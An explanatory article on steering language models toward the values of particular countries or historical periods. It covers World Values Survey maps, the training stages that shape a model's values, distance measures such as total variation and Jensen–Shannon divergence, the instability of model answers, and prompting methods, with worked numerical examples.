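# Steering language models toward the values of a given culture or historical period

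## What a value profile is and where a model gets one

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text. When people ask them about abortion, religion or raising children, their answers tend to favour recognisable sets of values. Steering a model toward the values of a culture or period means changing the model or its input until its answers resemble those that people of that country or time would give. The target may be the values of Egyptians as recorded in opinion surveys, or those of people in England in 1913.

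Interviewers for the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of social, political, moral and religious values, show people a list of qualities that children can learn at home and let them choose up to five as especially important. *Parenting priorities* (King's College London, 2023) compares the answers across 24 countries. In Egypt, 56% of respondents chose obedience and 14% chose independence. In Norway, where a European sister survey asked the same question, 17% chose obedience and 85% chose independence. Because people can choose several qualities, the shares do not add up to 100%, and a low share for one does not imply a high share for the other. In Poland, for example, only 21% chose obedience and 28% chose independence, while 81% chose hard work.

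People in the same country give different answers at different times. Half of British respondents chose obedience in 1998, and 11% did in 2022. The list of qualities changed slightly between rounds of the survey, which could account for a few points of the drop but hardly for 39. There is less data for earlier decades, but the sociologist Duane Alwin traced a similar shift in the United States in *From obedience to autonomy: changes in traits desired in children, 1924–1978*. Nobody polled England in 1913, so an answer distribution for that year has to be estimated from what people wrote, and the writers were not a representative sample. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk on models trained only on old text, Evans points out that some groups left far more diaries and recorded conversations than others.

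A model can have an answer distribution too. Researchers can ask it the question many times and count the answers, or ask it for percentages. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models from 2026 for percentages, repeating each query ten times. On average, the models put independence at 34.5% and obedience at 31.3%, compared with 49.7% and 37.9% among all survey respondents pooled. The models' shares were lower than the survey's for all four qualities analyzed, so the shortfall on independence means little by itself. The gap between independence and obedience is more interesting. It was about three points in the models' answers and twelve in the survey, although the two averages may not weight countries the same way.

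Daryani and colleagues asked the models to estimate what a population would answer. Other researchers ask a model for its own answer, which can produce different results. *Expressed values* are the positions a model takes when it answers questions that call for a normative judgement, whether or not it holds them as convictions. A *value profile* is a set of numbers that summarises expressed values across many questions or dimensions. A *target profile* is the profile of the country, group or period that someone steers the model toward.

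Researchers choose how many numbers a profile holds. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses six, computed from a 24-item questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) combines a questionnaire on six moral dimensions with 19 WVS questions about what is justifiable. The most common profile has two numbers, which give a position on a map.

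### The World Values Survey and its map

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started the World Values Survey (WVS) in 1981 as an extension of the European Values Study, as *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) recounts. The survey now covers 120 countries over seven waves, the latest from 2017 to 2022. A national sample usually has 1,000 to 4,000 people.

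Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel reduced ten of the survey's indicators to two dimensions, the *Inglehart–Welzel axes*. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Its indicators are the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, the justifiability of abortion, and the question about children. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. Its indicators are happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign petitions, the justifiability of homosexuality, and a choice between national goals such as keeping order and protecting free speech. *DVMap* (2026) gives an example country for each quarter of the resulting map: Australia (secular-rational, self-expression), Mexico (traditional, self-expression), Vietnam (secular-rational, survival),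 and Nigeria (traditional, survival).

Daryani and colleagues replace the factor analysis with a recipe that a reader can follow by hand. For each component they compute

z = s × (m − μ) / σ

where m is the population's mean answer, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all respondents, and s is +1 or −1, so that higher scores always point toward the secular-rational or self-expressive end. For independence μ is 0.497 and σ is 0.500. Egypt's 14% therefore gives −0.71 and Norway's 85% gives +0.71. For obedience μ is 0.379, σ is 0.485 and the sign flips, which gives −0.37 for Egypt and +0.43 for Norway. The position on the traditional–secular axis is the plain average of eight such scores, four of them from the question about children. The other axis averages five.

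The map is an imperfect target, partly because data is missing for some countries. Daryani and colleagues kept a component for a country only if more than half of the respondents had answered it in every wave, so Egypt lost three of its thirteen components: the importance of God, abortion and homosexuality. Such gaps are most frequent in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies, which are often the ones researchers want a model to imitate better. The axes may also not suit models. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that Inglehart considered the self-expression dimension almost impossible to miss in a broad range of societies, but his finding was about people. A model that gives a liberal answer on homosexuality won't necessarily give the answers on trust and petitions that tend to go with it in a human population.

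Unsteered models sit on the self-expression side of the map. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) could place in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* fell there, whether their developers were American, European or Chinese. On the other axis, six were secular-rational and four were traditional. The exact positions are unreliable, because changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries. When the prompt named no country, the newer models that Daryani and colleagues tested gave answers close to those they gave for Uruguay, Argentina, the United States or Taiwan.

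### Why anyone would move a model

Some social scientists use models as stand-ins for human respondents, which they call "silicon samples". They do this for living populations because surveys are expensive, and for past ones because the dead can't be surveyed. Evans imagines a conversation with someone from 1700, or a test of how surprising a new idea would have looked to a reader of its own time. The objection is that a simulated population may match the real average but misrepresent the people in it. Daryani and colleagues cite several studies in which synthetic participants blurred the differences between groups or misrepresented minorities. *Flattening* means matching a group's average more closely by losing the disagreement within the group. Researchers can check for it in a living population by using a survey, but they have no such check for 1700.

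A company or a public service may instead want a model that suits its users in a particular country. Sukiennik and colleagues, who have customer-service chatbots in mind, told ten models from 2023 and 2024 to answer as an average person from each of twenty countries. The answers for all twenty fell near the middle of the scales. They therefore divided each country's true distance from the global average by the models' error for that country, so that models would not score well on a country just because it lies near the middle. The United States scored 1.99, Germany 1.13, China 0.87 and Bangladesh 0.59. Newer models tell countries apart much better, but matching a country more closely doesn't settle which of its people the model should suit. In the survey, 44% of Egyptians did not choose obedience, and a parent in Cairo who asks for advice may be one of them.

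The remaining purpose is to study whether AI could entrench present values. Suppose millions of British parents had relied since 1998 on a model that had learned that year's public opinion. It would have kept recommending obedience while the public came to value it less, or perhaps public opinion would have changed more slowly. The concern is greater if later models are trained on model-written text. It led to ProgressGym, a collection of models trained on the text of successive centuries. Direct evidence of entrenchment in society is hard to find, but Daryani and colleagues found a related effect in models, which they call temporal flattening. When the prompt gave no year, the models' picture of a country most resembled a survey taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. When prompts did give years, the models reproduced only 45% to 68% of the typical change in the ten countries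 whose values had moved steadily in one direction. This shows that the models' picture of societies is dated and rather static, but the study did not test whether such a picture slows change in the societies themselves.

### How training gives a model its values

Training usually proceeds in stages, and different material enters at each.

The first stage is *pretraining* on a very large body of text, mostly web pages, books and computer code. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the sum of −log p(next word | the words before it). The text includes advice columns, sermons and school novels, which express their writers' various attitudes to obedience. The resulting *base model* has learned to continue text in the manner of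 whoever seems to be writing, and Evans stresses that nothing in this stage rewards it for being right.

*Continued pretraining* is an optional step that trains an existing model further on the same next-word objective, using a chosen body of text such as Arabic newspapers or nineteenth-century books.

In *instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from requests paired with good responses, written by people or another model. If an example response advises a worried parent to explain rules rather than enforce them, the model learns that attitude along with the format.

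In *preference optimization*, a human or machine rater picks the better of two responses to the same request, and training makes responses like it more likely. In the older method, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce responses the second scores highly. More direct methods skip the second model and adjust the first model's weights using the pairs themselves. Both approaches build the raters' tastes and the guidelines they follow into the model.

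Researchers disagree about which training stage matters most for values. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, lean toward the later stages. They cite David Rozado's finding that most conversational models give left-leaning answers to political tests while their base versions give fairly neutral ones, and they add that raters come largely from rich Western countries. Rozado's comparison is suggestive, but base models are not built to answer questionnaires, and their neutral average could come from scattered answers. Sukiennik and colleagues point to pretraining because models matched a country better the more web text existed in its main language. The United States is so far from the other nineteen countries on both measures that it may account for much of the correlation. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that the composition of the training data explains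 the pattern, since three Chinese models trained on a great deal of Chinese text still landed on the self-expression side. They suspect that part of the result comes from the questionnaire, which they gave to every model in English.

### Where one can intervene

Each stage offers a place to change the profile, and so does the finished model while it runs. The deeper interventions generally cost more.

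| Place | What changes | Cost | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The words before the question | A sentence; works on any model | Lasts for one conversation |
| Internal activations | A vector added to the model's intermediate values as it runs | A set of contrasting examples and access to the model's internals | Weights stay the same; the effect ends when the vector is removed |
| Fine-tuning on survey or cultural data | Some or all of the weights | From minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) | Persists, but may not carry over to other questions or groups |
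| Instruction tuning and preference optimization | The weights, through example answers or comparisons | Thousands of examples or ratings, often more | Alters how the model answers almost everything |
| Continued pretraining | The weights, through a large body of chosen text | A corpus and much more computing | Alters the model's general habits of language; earlier training remains underneath |
| Pretraining from scratch | Everything | An entire corpus; for the largest models, hundreds of millions of dollars | The model never learns from the text left out |

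The low figure for fine-tuning comes from Czolgowski and Iyasele, who used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With fewer than 1,200 training pairs and under 15 minutes on a single GPU, they reduced the mismatch between Bielik, a Polish model, and human survey answers by 16.8%. The groups that the model matched worst were all American before the training and all elderly Chinese afterwards. Even brief fine-tuning can shift error from one group to another, and a researcher who tests only the target group will not notice.

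Pretraining a model on period text is an expensive approach. Evans estimates that a model might need 50 trillion words and that a state-of-the-art one costs more than $200 million to train. No archive from 1900 holds anything like that much text, and the period-trained models that researchers have built are far smaller. The advantage is that a model pretrained only on text from before 1914 contains no later facts or opinions, provided the corpus contains no modern prefaces or misdated books. A modern model prompted to answer as an Englishman of 1913 was still trained on text about the two world wars, and its weights still reflect a century of later opinion. The period model must still be trained to answer questions, and the example answers used for this will be modern unless someone makes them from period material.

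## Measuring the distance between a model and a target

Steering has worked if the model's answers are closer to the target afterwards than before. To test this, researchers choose questions, get answers from the model, combine the answers into a profile and compute its distance from the target profile. The choices made at each step can change the result as much as the steering does.

The questions usually come from an existing survey, because people have already answered those, but few can be given to a model unchanged. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) excluded World Values Survey questions about income, health and personal experience, which left 143. He also replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life" so that the models would refuse less often. However, rewording can add noise. Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because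 one model sometimes refused to say how important God is. When they returned to the survey's wording, the noise in the typical model's answers fell by about a third.

### Getting an answer

In a *forced-choice* test, the prompt lists the options and tells the model to pick one. Models normally choose each next word partly at random, so a researcher can ask the question 100 times and count the answers. But ten of the 25 studies in Libovický's overview used either a single sampled answer or *greedy decoding*, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. Neither gives a distribution of answers. In his own tests, the estimated distance from the American average settled only after about 100 samples.

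*Token probabilities* make the repetition unnecessary. Some providers let researchers read the probabilities that a model gives to the possible next tokens (words or word fragments). Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used them with 116 short scenes of wrongdoing, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. The model rates each scene from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The score is

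E = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃

where the s are the three most probable ratings and the p are their probabilities. If a model gives 60% to a rating of 3, 30% to a rating of 4 and 5% to a rating of 2, it scores 3.10. The missing 5% counts as zero here. Dividing by 0.95 would correct for that and give 3.26.

Researchers can also let the model write *free text* and have a second model, the judge, classify it. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to label answers as agreeing with a political statement, disagreeing, or neither. On 200 answers that they had also labelled by hand, GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for answers from one model and 100% for answers from another. Both scores are well above the 79% that a judge would have got by always replying "disagree". *Value Drifts*, a study of later training stages, uses a similar stance measure. Other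 researchers give the model a scenario in which it has to act on a value.

The method used to obtain a model's survey answers strongly affects how consistent they are. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such methods on ten openly available models, using 32 million simulated answers to American and German political surveys. The researchers relabelled the options or reversed their order to check whether the model still gave the same answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models scored 0.27 when the researchers read the probabilities of the first token, 0.74 when software restricted the output to valid options, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. One reason for the low first-token score is that a model may start with "My answer is", in which case the first token carries little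 information about the answer.

Ahnert and colleagues generally got the best match to the distribution of human answers by asking the model to write out a probability for every option, much as Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages. But Ahnert and colleagues wanted to predict how a described person would vote, and the best method for that may not be the best way to measure a model's own answers. For example, a model could write down accurate percentages for Egypt and still give every Egyptian user the same advice based on American values.

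### From answers to a distance

Suppose a survey question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In the target population, 40% choose the first option, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. Before steering, the model's shares are 5%, 15%, 50% and 30%. After steering, they are 30%, 35%, 25% and 10%.

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

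TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is ½ (0.35 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.20) = 0.50 before steering and ½ (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.10 after steering. To match the target, the model would have to switch half of its answers to another option before steering, and a tenth of them after.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their average, M = ½ (P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

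Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which some studies use alone to compare people with the model. This divergence becomes infinite if the model never chooses an option that some people chose. Comparing each distribution with the average of the two avoids this problem and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

| Model's answers | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Difference in mean answer |
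|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering (0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| After steering (0.30, 0.35, 0.25, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Second option every time (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0 |

Steering reduced total variation to a fifth of its original value and Jensen–Shannon divergence to about a twenty-fifth, so whether steering seems to have removed 80% or 96% of the error may depend only on the measure. (The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, also fell to about a fifth.) The last row shows an extreme case of flattening, a model that picks the second option every time. Its mean matches the target's exactly, so comparing only means would show no error, but by the other two measures it is further from the target than the unsteered model.

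Total variation ignores the order of the options, so moving an answer from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as moving it to "strongly disagree". For ordered scales, Ahnert and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, which also accounts for how many places each answer has to move. In the example, the distance falls from 1.05 places to 0.15, and it is 0.80 for the model that always picks the second option.

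The same result can also look better or worse depending on the formula used to convert the distance into a score. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports similarity to human experts both as 1 − JSD and as 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² divides each squared difference by the expected value. Most models looked close to the experts on the first score and far from them on the second. The unsteered model in the example would score 0.78 on the first and 0.45 on the second, with χ² computed from shares.

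A model's distance from its target is easier to interpret when compared with the distances between real populations. Libovický rescaled answers to run from 0 to 1 and computed the mean squared difference between national averages. The difference was 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. A small Mistral model was 0.022 from the United States when it reasoned before answering and he sampled its answers. With greedy decoding, the same model was 0.188 away, further than any two of the countries were from each other. A model can also be close to a country by accident. Sukiennik and colleagues corrected for this kind of accident, and before the correction India had the smallest distance of their twenty countries.

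All these measures treat questions one at a time, but in a human population the answers to different questions are correlated. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický computed the correlation between every pair of questions, for people and for repeated runs of a model, and measured how far apart the two sets of correlations were. Between countries this distance was 0.64 to 0.95. For the Mistral setup that came so close to American averages it was 1.62, because the model's answers were much more strongly correlated than people's are. A Llama model that matched the averages less well did better, at 1.29. These models are small and old, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. But a steered model could have the same problem, and a question-by-question distance would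 not reveal it.

### Why cosine similarity misleads

Some profiles contain scores on several values rather than shares of answers to one question. ProgressGym's evaluation, for example, has 19 dimensions. A popular way to compare such profiles is *cosine similarity*, which treats each as an arrow starting from zero and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

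Suppose the target scores 0.6 on obedience and 0.7 on independence, while the model scores 0.8 and 0.5. The order of the two values is reversed, but the cosine similarity is (0.48 + 0.35) / (0.922 × 0.943), or about 0.95, which most readers would take for near-perfect agreement.

The similarity is high because all the numbers are positive, so the two arrows point in roughly the same direction even when the profiles differ. If all the scores in two profiles lie between 0.4 and 0.8, their similarity cannot fall below 0.80, however many values the profiles cover.

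Subtracting 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, from each score gives (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0), and the similarity drops to about 0.45. This is less misleading, but it is still positive for two profiles with opposite rankings. Subtracting each profile's own average instead turns the measure into an ordinary correlation, which is −1 here. With only two values, however, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless a profile's two scores are equal. Cosine similarity also ignores magnitude. After subtracting 0.5, the profiles (0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.9) have a similarity of 1, even though the second is twice as far from the midpoint on both values. A paper that reports cosine similarity should at least include what was subtracted and how two very different countries would score.

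### Is there anything stable to measure?

A good distance measure doesn't help if the model's answers depend mainly on how the question is asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind this kind of research: that a model's cultural leanings are stable, that its leanings on a few issues predict those on others, and that prompts can steer it to a given culture. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, generally with random sampling turned off and three runs per query.

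The test of *stability* used 180 questions with human answers from 15 countries. The four options were listed in ascending or descending order, and the models had to reply with either an option's number or its text. Neither change affects what the question means, but all five models changed their answers significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the same data.

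The researchers also tested stability indirectly, by having the models judge job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then rated the letters while the researchers changed one part of the task at a time. They varied whether the model compared the two letters or rated each alone, how many points the scale had, whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach, and whether the model had to give reasons first. Of the 24 combinations of change and dimension, 13 showed a significant effect at the 1% level. Asking for reasons had the largest effect (0.77, on long-term versus short-term orientation) but almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015).

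People would show some of this variation too. As Khan and colleagues point out, human judgements also depend on whether people compare two things or rate each alone. A job applicant and a hiring manager may also reasonably prefer different letters. The effect of option order is harder to excuse.

To test *extrapolability*, the researchers told the models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as typical people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by the resulting scores on all six dimensions, then again using only some of the dimensions, and compared the groupings on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical. Agreement was close to chance with one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 as they added more. Some of that rise is automatic, since the six-dimension grouping already includes the dimensions they added.

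The real human data showed the same pattern, so this is not a defect of models. The choice of dimensions also matters. Indulgence versus restraint strengthened the groupings most among real countries, while uncertainty avoidance did so for the models, though the comparison is rough because each model answered for only 13 of the 65 countries. A model that has moved toward Egypt on obedience may therefore not have moved toward Egypt on anything else, so researchers have to test other questions separately.

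In the test of *steerability*, each model was told to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries, and its answers were compared with the real ones. The distance between a model and a human population was on average 6.14 times the distance between two human populations. Using software to optimise the prompt on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94 on the other half. Even then, a country's answers were closer on average to those of another country than to those of a model told to imitate it.

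That gap somewhat overstates the models' distance from the countries. The countries' profiles appear to be average answers, which can fall between two options, while a model has to pick one. On a four-point scale, rounding alone can add as much as 0.17 to the distance on each question. That could explain a modest part of the 1.94 ratio and very little of the 6.14. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows how much the result depends on the prompt.

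Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality, based on questions that forced it to choose whom to save. In a final case study, Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries, with and without the option "no preference". The model ranked some countries above others when it had to choose, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when it could. Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely produced the ranking. That seems right as a warning against the phrase "deeply ingrained biases", but the forced answers could still matter, because a model that sorts requests for aid has no neutral option and even a small leaning would have consequences.

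### What later studies found

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the instability question by question, on twelve models. They asked each question ten times with the same prompt, and also with 30 prompts that differed in tone and wording. For each model and question they computed

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation over the repeated runs, σ_prompt the standard deviation over the prompts, and σ_culture the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. The question about abortion was the least reliable and the one about children's qualities the most reliable. Model size was no guarantee. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two.

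These results confirm the instability that Khan and colleagues found, but the ratio doesn't quite fit a steering study because its denominator depends on which other models are in the panel. If all twelve gave nearly the same answer, even a little noise would produce a high ratio. Someone steering one model needs to know whether the change is larger than the noise, and can check by running the same rephrased prompts before and after steering. A fall in total variation from 0.50 to 0.10 would mean little if rewording alone moved the model by 0.40.

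Refusals can also distort the measured distance. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer the questions on abortion and homosexuality under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, declined to answer the one on national pride. These questions are among those that separate cultures most, so a steered model can appear closer to its target if a researcher drops them.

Stable answers aren't necessarily meaningful either. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models rank value statements repeatedly. It reports a correlation between repeated rankings of 1.000 for two Qwen3 models and only 0.473 for GPT-5.1, but also finds that a highly repeatable ranking can fail to resemble the structure of human values. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) summarises work by Shen and colleagues that compared three ways of probing values. Small changes to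 the input changed the results of all three, and the measured values were only weakly related to what the models did in value-laden scenarios.

The larger models that Ahnert and colleagues tested were fairly consistent when the output format was well chosen. Khan and colleagues' numbers come from five models that are now old, but their method is still a good test for any new model. It changes irrelevant details and compares the effect with real differences between countries.

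### Forced choice and free text

People who worry about a model's values usually care about the advice and essays it writes, but users rarely ask it to answer multiple-choice questions. Röttger and colleagues used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements with four options and no neutral one, to examine how much this difference matters. They found twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which forced the model to pick an option.

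Without such pressure, models often didn't pick an option. Of ten models from 2023, four gave no valid answers, and the most compliant gave valid answers for 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 said that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were outright refusals. So for most of these statements, forcing a choice replaced a balanced answer with a one-sided one.

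They then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write short opinion pieces and similar texts on the same statements. For 19 statements with GPT-3.5 and 23 with Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. No statement showed the reverse. This one-sided pattern suggests that the format itself pushes models toward agreement or disagreement, whatever the statement says. The free-text prompts still told the models to take a clear stance, and the answers were not very stable. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 took both sides on 13 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 10.

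It isn't clear that free-text answers always differ from fixed-option ones. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls the direction of the effect disputed. Some researchers found stronger cultural leanings once they removed the fixed options, while others found much the same answers in both formats. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, citing Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on many different political tests. This is a fair defence of claims about which way a model leans, but a weaker one of claims about its exact position. Changing "how do you perceive" to "state your opinion" moved GPT-3.5 further across the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

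The right format depends on what the model is for. A researcher who wants a stand-in for survey respondents needs answers in the survey's format, so that they can be compared with the human data. A company that steers a chatbot toward Egyptian values should look at the advice it gives, because a model that picks Egyptian answers on a questionnaire may not give advice that reflects Egyptian values. However, researchers rarely have a human distribution to compare free text with, because few surveys ask large numbers of people to write, for example, advice to a worried parent.

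Another advantage of free text, which *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) takes from survey research, is that open questions work better when the researcher doesn't know all the possible answers in advance, as is often the case for the past. A list of options from 2020 may leave out the position that most people held in 1913.

### Targets from before opinion polls

Often there is no target distribution for the past. When the World Values Survey started in 1981, someone who had been 20 in 1913 was 88. Regular polling of representative samples began only in the 1930s, with George Gallup in the United States. Researchers who steer a model toward an earlier time have to build the target from other sources.

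Another option is to use a program that counts words or classifies passages in the period's books, newspapers and letters, and turns the results into value scores. The people who wrote and published were richer, more educated and more often male than average, and they did not print everything they thought. Language also changes, so a classifier trained on modern text might take "your obedient servant", once a routine way to end a letter, as a sign of deference. If the model was trained on the same newspapers that supplied the target, a close match shows that it has learned what the newspapers printed, but not necessarily what their readers believed.

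Researchers can also work backwards from later polls. The earliest polls are closest in time, but Gallup designed his first samples to represent voters, and they included too few women and Black Americans. Extending a later trend into the past is risky. For example, a straight line through the British figures for obedience in 1998 and 2022 passes 100% in about 1967. Researchers can instead treat the answers of the oldest respondents in an early survey as the views they held when young. But people change their minds as they age, and the poor are underrepresented among the oldest respondents because they die younger.

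Historians can fill in the questionnaire for the period or judge whether a model's answers sound right. They can recognise irony and convention where a program can't. However, they rely on many of the same surviving documents, and they know what happened next. They are probably better at describing a typical attitude than at estimating what share of people held it, and total variation requires the full distribution. Agreement among several historians helps only a little, since they may have learned the same view from the same books.

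Researchers can test any of these methods on a period that has surveys, such as Britain in the 1990s, by comparing the estimates with the real survey answers. The error for 1913 is probably larger, so the error measured this way is a likely lower bound.

Suppose the target in the worked example, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, came from old newspapers, and the true shares were 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%. The total variation between the estimate and the truth is 0.15. The steered model, which is 0.10 from the estimated target, is 0.25 from the true shares, and the unsteered model is 0.60 from them instead of 0.50. Steering still brought the model 0.35 closer, rather than 0.40, but the remaining distance is two and a half times as large as it appeared. A rough target can therefore show that a model moved toward a period's values, even when it is far too rough to show whether the model matches them.

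## Prompting a model to answer as another culture

The easiest way to steer a model is to say in the prompt whose answers it should give. This leaves the weights unchanged but changes the probabilities of the words that follow. If the prompt starts with "You are an average human being born in Thailand", answers associated with Thai people in the training text become more probable. Some of that text came from Thais and some from foreigners writing about Thailand, and the prompt doesn't distinguish between them.

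### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt names a country. It can say that the user comes from Egypt, tell the model to answer as if it came from Egypt, or ask how someone from Egypt would answer. People who use such prompts assume that models have learned which values go with which nationality. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos et al., 2026) found this assumption to be only partly true.

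A detailed *persona* describes a kind of person rather than a whole nation. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) gave models the region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status of real survey respondents in Egypt and the United States, then compared each answer with that respondent's own. Such traits predict opinions only weakly. Hu and Collier, cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, found that these traits explain less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. Abels and colleagues instead describe the person's values. They turn each of a respondent's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into a short description, then have the model answer other survey questions as that person. This gives the model information it would otherwise have to infer from nationality.

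Another option is to ask in the local language. AlKhamissi and colleagues suppose that a model stores what it learned from Arabic text in a part of its network that an Arabic prompt activates. *Implicit bias in digital health* suggests something similar, and notes that the interview language can also influence people's answers in surveys. If this is right, the effect should depend on how much Arabic text the model was trained on, and the results roughly fit. Arabic prompts raised the similarity to Egyptian respondents from 47.1 to 50.2 out of 100 for GPT-3.5, and from 46.2 to 49.5 for AceGPT, which had extra training on Arabic text. They lowered it from 48.0 to 44.7 for Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English. GPT-3.5's similarity to American respondents was 66.0 with English prompts, so even its improvement with Arabic prompts closed only about a sixth of the gap between the two groups.

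Researchers can also put example answers in the prompt so that the model infers what kind of person it is imitating. Abels and colleagues found that using respondents' raw answers this way worked much less well than describing the same values in words. Similarly, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found that including passages of period prose in the prompt did not make a modern model write convincing period prose.

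Finally, the prompt can ask the model to reason about the respondent's circumstances before answering. AlKhamissi and colleagues' version, *anthropological prompting*, tells the model to consider how an insider and an outsider would see the question, and how the person's social position and experience might matter. The model then bases its answer on text that includes this reasoning. With English prompts, the method raised GPT-3.5's similarity to Egyptians from 48.3 to 51.0, about as much as switching to Arabic had. The comparison slightly favored the ordinary prompt, which used the majority vote of five answers, while anthropological prompting used only one answer.

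### The early result for country names

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested country names on a much larger scale. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 covered five OpenAI models. Each model answered the ten questions behind the map, first as an average human being and then as someone born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. Egypt was left out because of gaps in its survey data. The researchers turned off random sampling and, except for GPT-3, averaged over ten wordings of the prompt. They then measured the straight-line distance on the map between the model's position and the country's.

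| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries in the last column doesn't reliably indicate the size of the effect. Prompting moved GPT-3 closer to four in five countries but reduced its mean distance by only 12%, while GPT-4o moved closer to fewer countries but its mean distance fell by 35%.

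The averages also hide large differences between countries. When GPT-4o was told to answer as someone from the country, its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. That is as far as it was from the average country without the instruction. Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland had results similar to Finland's. GPT-4o started so close to Finland that it had almost no room to improve, but that doesn't explain why it moved more than two units away, or why its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

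In this study, the models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries when the prompt named no country. Czolgowski and Iyasele write that the resemblance held "regardless of the cultural context specified in the prompt", which implies that naming a country had no effect, but they later report the improvement from naming one for 71% to 81% of countries.

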